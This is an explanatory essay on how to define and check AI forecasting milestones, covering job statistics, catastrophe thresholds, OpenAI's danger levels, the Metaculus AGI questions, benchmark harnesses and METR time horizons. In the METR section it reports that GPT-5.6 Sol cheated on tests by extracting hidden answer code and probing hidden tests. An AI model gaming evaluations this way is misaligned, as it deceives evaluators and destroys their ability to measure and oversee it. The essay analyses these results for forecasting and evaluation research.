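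The gap may be an early sign of larger losses, since employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff. It could also stay confined to beginners, or narrow as they move into other work. A forecaster can use it to reject the claims that AI has had no effect on jobs and that it has already caused mass unemployment. To forecast unemployment in 2030, they would still need to know whether the gap is spreading to people in their thirties and whether the young people who weren't hired found jobs elsewhere. The employment and adoption figures are poor measures of what the newest AI systems can do, because they reflect systems that firms bought months ago and are still learning to use.

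### Counting deaths

Deaths are a clearer measure of severity, and the Forecasting Research Institute used them in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the institute asked superforecasters and specialists about the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons and disease. A *catastrophe* was an event in which more than 10% of humans died within five years. *Extinction* again meant a world population below 5,000.

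These were the median forecasts of a catastrophe due to AI:

| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity) from any cause by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction (the death of nearly all of it). The median specialist gave 20% and 6%. The superforecasters' figure was therefore nine times as high for catastrophe as for extinction, and the specialists' a little over three times as high. Because the gap is so large, anyone quoting the tournament on "existential risk" needs to specify the threshold.

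Both thresholds are very high. Ten per cent of today's population is more than 800 million people. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of humanity over six years, so a war that killed the same share today would fall far short of a catastrophe on this definition. The time limit also excludes slower killing. If AI killed 9% of people in every five-year period, that would never count as a catastrophe, even though AI would have killed more than half the population in under 40 years, ignoring births.

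A takeover that killed few people would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction, even if humans never regained control. Two forecasters could therefore give the same answer to the tournament's question, a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and still disagree about how likely takeover is. One might give takeover a 5% chance and expect any takeover to kill more than a tenth of humanity. The other might give takeover a 20% chance and think one takeover in four would be that deadly.

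The tournament probably used deaths because they are much easier to define and count than a loss of control. A low forecast of catastrophe reassures someone worried about takeover only if they also know how deadly the forecaster expects a takeover to be.

### What a developer's danger level measures

AI companies use much lower thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines *severe harm* as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means 5,000, the tournament's threshold for catastrophe is more than 100,000 times as high.

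OpenAI tests its models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, and defines two levels. A model is *High* if its abilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical ones also need them during development.

For cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

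Under this system, OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if its effects would be immediate or nobody could feasibly remedy them. AI that slowly put millions of people out of work might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage without meeting that condition. A model's low danger level therefore shouldn't reassure a labour ministry worried about job losses, because OpenAI didn't design the levels to measure that risk.

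GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Astra reaching this level, and it confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

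Two days later, OpenAI released Astra broadly, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It could do so because the Critical level describes what the model could enable without safeguards, and OpenAI believes its safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. They include monitors that can stop suspicious activity and limits on access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the rules on cyber requests, Astra was harder to misuse than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it is the more dangerous model. Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts, compared with 59% for Sol.

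Damage also depends on how many people try to misuse a Critical model, how often the safeguards stop them, whether rivals release something similar with weaker safeguards, and how quickly defenders fix the flaws that AI finds, so the Critical designation isn't a forecast of damage. Sarma and colleagues likewise want safety measures to consider whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. A Critical model that mostly helped defenders could even reduce losses.

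Damage can also come before AI reaches these levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It points out that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. It also expects small-scale misuse to come before large-scale misuse, and a company that notices the early misuse can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers. This is reassuring about that company's model, but less so if thieves have copied it.

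Forecasters who use these levels should also specify which version of the framework they mean. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, so "Critical" may not mean the same thing in a later announcement.

### A ministry, an insurer and a takeover researcher

The right measure of severity depends on whose losses matter, so a labour ministry, an insurer that covers cyberattacks and a researcher on AI takeover may each need a different milestone.

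The ministry wants to know when to expand retraining, so it chooses the point when employment of young people in exposed jobs falls 40% below that of their peers. This is about twice the present gap, and the ministry can check it in ordinary statistics.

The insurer worries about having to pay many claims at once. It covers 5,000 firms. Each year 2% of them suffer a successful attack, at an average cost of $1 million, so claims total $100 million a year. If criminals got better AI and the rate tripled, claims would rise to $300 million, and the insurer could raise its premiums. But if one attack on widely used software hit 40% of its customers, it would owe $2 billion almost at once. That could bankrupt it, though $2 billion is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The insurer therefore chooses as its milestone the first AI-assisted attack that costs the whole insurance industry more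 than $10 billion.

The researcher chooses takeover-capable AI. The table shows when the world would reach each milestone in three invented futures.

| Future | Jobs milestone | Cyber-loss milestone | Takeover-capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap office AI spreads quickly | 2028 | 2036 | 2041 |
| Criminals obtain a hacking model | 2035 | 2028 | 2040 |
| AI research speeds up in secret | 2033 | 2034 | 2030 |

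If cheap office AI spreads quickly, the jobs milestone is useful to the ministry, but an insurer that treated it as a sign of cyber danger would raise premiums eight years too early and lose customers to competitors. The researcher who relied on it would announce an emergency 13 years too early, because software that handles invoices well enough to replace junior staff may be bad at seizing power. If AI research speeds up in secret, the milestone comes three years after takeover-capable AI, so the researcher who waited for it would get no warning.

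If criminals obtained a hacking model, the cyber-loss milestone would mislead both the ministry and the researcher. The ministry would expand retraining in 2028, seven years before young workers needed it and before anyone knew which jobs would disappear. The researcher might take a huge loss as evidence that AI was close to taking control, even though people had directed the attack and the AI had no aims of its own. If cheap office AI spread instead, a ministry that relied on cyber losses would start retraining eight years late.

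In the first two futures, takeover-capable AI arrives 5 to 13 years too late to be a useful milestone for the ministry or the insurer. They also can't use its arrival to estimate how many people will lose their jobs or how many claims will come in. But if research speeds up in secret, takeover-capable AI arrives before either of their milestones, and a takeover might leave both unable to carry out their plans. They would then have good reason to follow the researcher's forecast as well as their own, though the ministry couldn't use it to decide how many training places to pay for, or the insurer to decide what premium to charge.

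## What goes wrong when a milestone comes due?

A ministry, an insurer or a takeover researcher could choose a suitable milestone and still not know, when it came due, whether it had been reached. The test might no longer measure what they cared about, or its result might depend on a setting that nobody had specified. Both problems affected well-known AI milestones in 2025 and 2026.

### The Metaculus questions about AGI

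Two of the most quoted AGI forecasts come from questions on Metaculus. Each question counts AGI as having arrived when a single system passes four tests. The conditions below for the weaker question come from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Those for the stronger question come from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site.

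| Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a word such as "it" refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SATs | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
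| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial version, the judges ask questions chosen to expose the machine.

Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users the weaker question in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Their median date has moved back and forth since late 2025, while the date for the stronger question has only moved earlier. The last column gives the range that held the middle half of Metaculus users' probability in October 2026.

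| Question | October 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | October 2027 | August 2028 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Stronger | June 2033 | October 2032 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

AI may already have met most of the weaker conditions. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as met in February 2026. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

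That count is generous, because it combines three models and the question requires a single model. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes GPT-4.5 passing five-minute Turing tests, but Metaculus's administrators have said they expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The Loebner Prize no longer exists. Outsiders also can't check how many SATs were in a model's training data, since companies rarely publish that data.

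The obstacle is more likely a lack of incentive than the game itself. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a much stricter limit of 30 minutes, and in November 2025 its 62 forecasters expected an AI to manage that by April 2026. But no company gains much by making its best model play a game from 1984. The developers could also settle the question with a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the conditions, but they have little reason to make one.

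On 26 October 2026, forecasters put about a quarter of their probability on dates before 23 September. Putting probability on past dates makes sense here because the question resolves to the day when someone first publicly described the system, even if the judges recognise it later. A forecaster can therefore believe that the event has happened and still be waiting for a ruling.

The leading models met the stronger question's exam condition some time ago, and the requirement to assemble a model car is probably the main obstacle to resolution. Forecasters on another Metaculus question expect the first superintelligent AI 28 months after the weaker milestone. Counting from that milestone's median date of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the stronger question's median date. These forecasts seem inconsistent, since a superintelligence should be able to assemble a model car.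 However, only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, and adding medians is as risky as subtracting them.

Metaculus tried to allow for tests going out of date. It accepts a "sufficiently similar" demonstration of the robot skills, and the question's author and two AI experts can vote on disputed cases. By March 2026 it had also dropped the rule requiring at least 75% in every exam subject, as Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows. This was sensible, since one subject with a faulty answer key could have kept the whole question from resolving. But people who forecast before the change were predicting a slightly harder event. Manifold's copy of the question still has the rule, although Manifold promises to resolve the copy by the same criteria as Metaculus.

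None of this makes the tests better evidence of AGI. Critics point out that the tasks are all short, so an AI could pass every one and still be unable to replace most office workers. They also suspect that many forecasters ignore the conditions and answer according to their own idea of AGI. Anyone who quotes these dates should quote the conditions too.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

A *harness* is the software through which a model takes a test. It determines, for example, what the model can remember from one move to the next. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

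ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. People can solve all of the environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, this harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations.

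Astra's score on the Standard harness also depended on how much reasoning it did. It scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at a low setting, and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

Suppose someone had forecast that an AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. The forecast would have come true on one harness but not yet on the other.

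OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave the example of a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official harness. With OpenAI's harness, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

Many press reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made this mistake too, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

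ARC Prize now publishes labeled results for both the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness. A forecaster has to choose one in advance, based on the forecast's purpose. The Provider Adapter is better for estimating what customers can get out of a model, because they can use the same features. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark on the Standard harness, without special help from its developer.

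Comparisons with people need similar care. On the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In another set-up, it could also write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and planning tools for individual games. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results from that second set-up as the combined performance of the model and its software.

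### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon isn't how long the AI can keep running. The AI might take a few minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

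METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different results, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its trial submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

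| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years. That interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

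None of the three rules is clearly right, because stealing an answer doesn't show whether a model could have done the task honestly. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research.

A forecast that some AI would reach a horizon of 40 hours in 2026 would have failed on Sol's results under the first rule and come true under the other two. The criteria could have prevented this ambiguity by adopting METR's usual rule in advance. They could also have required the lower end of the confidence interval to pass 40 hours, so that one lucky estimate wasn't enough. Even then, METR's present tasks are too short to measure such a long horizon reliably, as it found with Claude Mythos Preview, so the criteria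 also have to say which later set of tasks would count.

### SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives an AI 500 real problems from software projects and runs hidden tests on its solutions. For a long time it was the usual measure of coding ability, and forecasters often asked when a model would reach 90%.

OpenAI helped screen the problems in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but in February 2026 it published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark as flawed.

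The audit implies that about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If their tests rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The real limit is probably higher, since a faulty test may accept some correct solutions. But a model that scored 95% might have done so partly by remembering what the tests checked for, and a forecaster would still have recorded a coding milestone.

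Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, so they recommend continually replacing them rather than looking for a definitive one. They also want organisations outside the leading AI companies to run the tests. Testers could add new questions every month, generate them during the test, or keep a private set under strict controls. Regular replacement makes cheating and memorisation harder, but it complicates long-range forecasts because 80% on the 2026 questions may not mean the same as 80% on the 2029 questions. One remedy is to keep some old private questions in every new edition and use them to compare scores across editions.

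### Claims that AGI has arrived

When a milestone has no agreed test, people can declare that AI has reached it. Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, because the model still couldn't do some useful mental work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She also thought AI agents were worse than people at learning on the job and using long-term memory flexibly. But she didn't find the argument very interesting, since AI systems were by then "pretty general and pretty intelligent".

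Similar claims followed the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called it the best model the foundation had tested. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove a system had this ability. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

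Forecasters can avoid disputes over whether a milestone has been reached by predicting whether someone will claim it has. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved as "no" with little difficulty. Such questions are useful for predicting announcements, but not much use for judging what AI can do. Terms less famous than "AGI" also cause disputes. For example, the forecasting service FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that OpenAI's "research intern" satisfied a milestone that required the system to be "autonomous".

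Cotra would fix this by describing in detail the consequences that made people care about the capability. "Virtually all cognitive tasks" can be interpreted in many ways, but it is much harder to claim that AI could already keep its own power stations running if every human died.

### Testing Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in late 2025, tries to make this prediction specific enough to be proven false.

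He inferred from Anthropic's descriptions that powerful AI could automate AI research almost completely, do nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of remote office jobs. There might not be enough chips to do all of this everywhere at once. He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027".

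Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in one place and "could emerge as soon as" in another, so he assumed a probability of about 50%. His own estimate was 6%. A well-calibrated forecaster's 50% forecasts fail half the time, so one failure would be weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement.

To avoid waiting until 2027, he worked out what should happen before then if Anthropic was right. He started from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI of this kind arrives 27 months after the point that real AI had reached by October 2025. Anthropic's date left 17 months, so he shortened each stage to about 60% of its length. Anthropic never endorsed the resulting checkpoints.

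| Due | Speed-up of research engineers | Work AI can usually complete |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Much greater | All research engineering |

By early November 2026, nobody had directly measured whether AI had met these checkpoints, but other evidence gives a rough idea. Greenblatt guessed that an AI's horizon on a company's own tasks is about half of what METR measures, so an eight-hour working day would correspond to 16 hours on METR's scale. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its horizon to be at least 16 hours, so AI seems to have met the first checkpoint roughly on time.

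For June, two working weeks would correspond to 160 hours. Sol reached that only if cheating counts as success.

The evidence about September is mixed. AI doesn't seem to have been able to do tasks that take many months, since OpenAI claimed only tasks of a few days that month and Claude had led just 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August. But the speed-up for engineers may have been larger than the checkpoint required. Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. On that estimate, the 1.9-fold pace that METR found at Anthropic would mean engineers were more than ten times faster, if AI caused all of the increase and wasn't also helping a lot with other parts of research.

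The December checkpoint looks very unlikely to be met, because in August people were still involved in all of Anthropic's AI research. Even so, AI has improved faster than Greenblatt expected. He had thought that by the end of 2026 it would be doing tasks that take nearly a day, and it seems to have reached that level about nine months early.

He had said in advance that a result between his forecast and the checkpoints would make him expect powerful AI sooner than before, and should probably make Anthropic expect it later. He also foresaw that by the end of 2026 METR's tasks might be too easy to give a meaningful answer, and planned to use other benchmarks and reports from engineers. Those sources now disagree, so the checkpoints show more clearly that AI beat his forecast than how close Anthropic was to being right.

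### Rewriting a bad milestone

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. By Anthropic's count, the prediction came true at the company about a year late. Redwood Research gives a reason to think the milestone matters little. In late 2025, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, yet they said it made them only 20 to 40% faster.

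Five questions help to find the gaps in a milestone like this one.

| Question | What the 90% forecast leaves open |
|---|---|
| Who judges? | Amodei named no judge, so the company would probably mark its own forecast |
| On what evidence? | The count could cover one company or the whole world, and could include scripts that people use once and delete |
| At what cost and reliability? | Code counts even if it is expensive, long-winded or full of bugs |
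| Capability or use? | The share measures use, which could stay low if engineers distrusted a capable system |
| What if the test disappears? | A company could stop publishing the figure |

Suppose that the forecaster really wants to know when AI could take over routine engineering at a leading AI company. Here is one way to rewrite the milestone:

> By 31 December 2028, an AI system at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI passes this test in two consecutive quarters. METR draws 100 tasks at random from the company's recent engineering work, using only tasks that it judges would take a skilled engineer one to three days without AI. The AI gets one attempt at each task, with the company's usual software and no human help after the instructions. It starts from the code as it stood before the work began and has not trained on any later version. On average, an attempt costs no more than an engineer's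 pay for the same task. Reviewers who don't know who wrote the code would accept at least 80 of the 100 results, and cheating counts as failure. The system need not be on sale or in everyday use. If METR can't run the test, the UK's AI Security Institute may run it instead. If nobody has completed the test at any of the three companies by the deadline, the forecast is void.

The AI has to pass the test twice because 100 tasks is a fairly small sample. An AI that would succeed at 75% of all such tasks has about a 15% chance of getting 80 or more right by luck. If it took the test every quarter, then over a year it would have a nearly 50% chance of passing at least once, but only about a 6% chance of passing twice in a row.

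The judge also needs permission to publish. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally block any conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For the rewritten milestone, each company would have to agree beforehand to let METR announce whether the company's system had passed.

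The new version is narrower than the question it is meant to answer, and it takes much more work to check than a percentage in a press release. METR would also have to estimate how long tasks take without AI, which gets harder as fewer engineers work that way. If a company refuses to take part, "void" is a better result than "no", because a company with a very capable secret system could have the strongest reason to keep the testers out.
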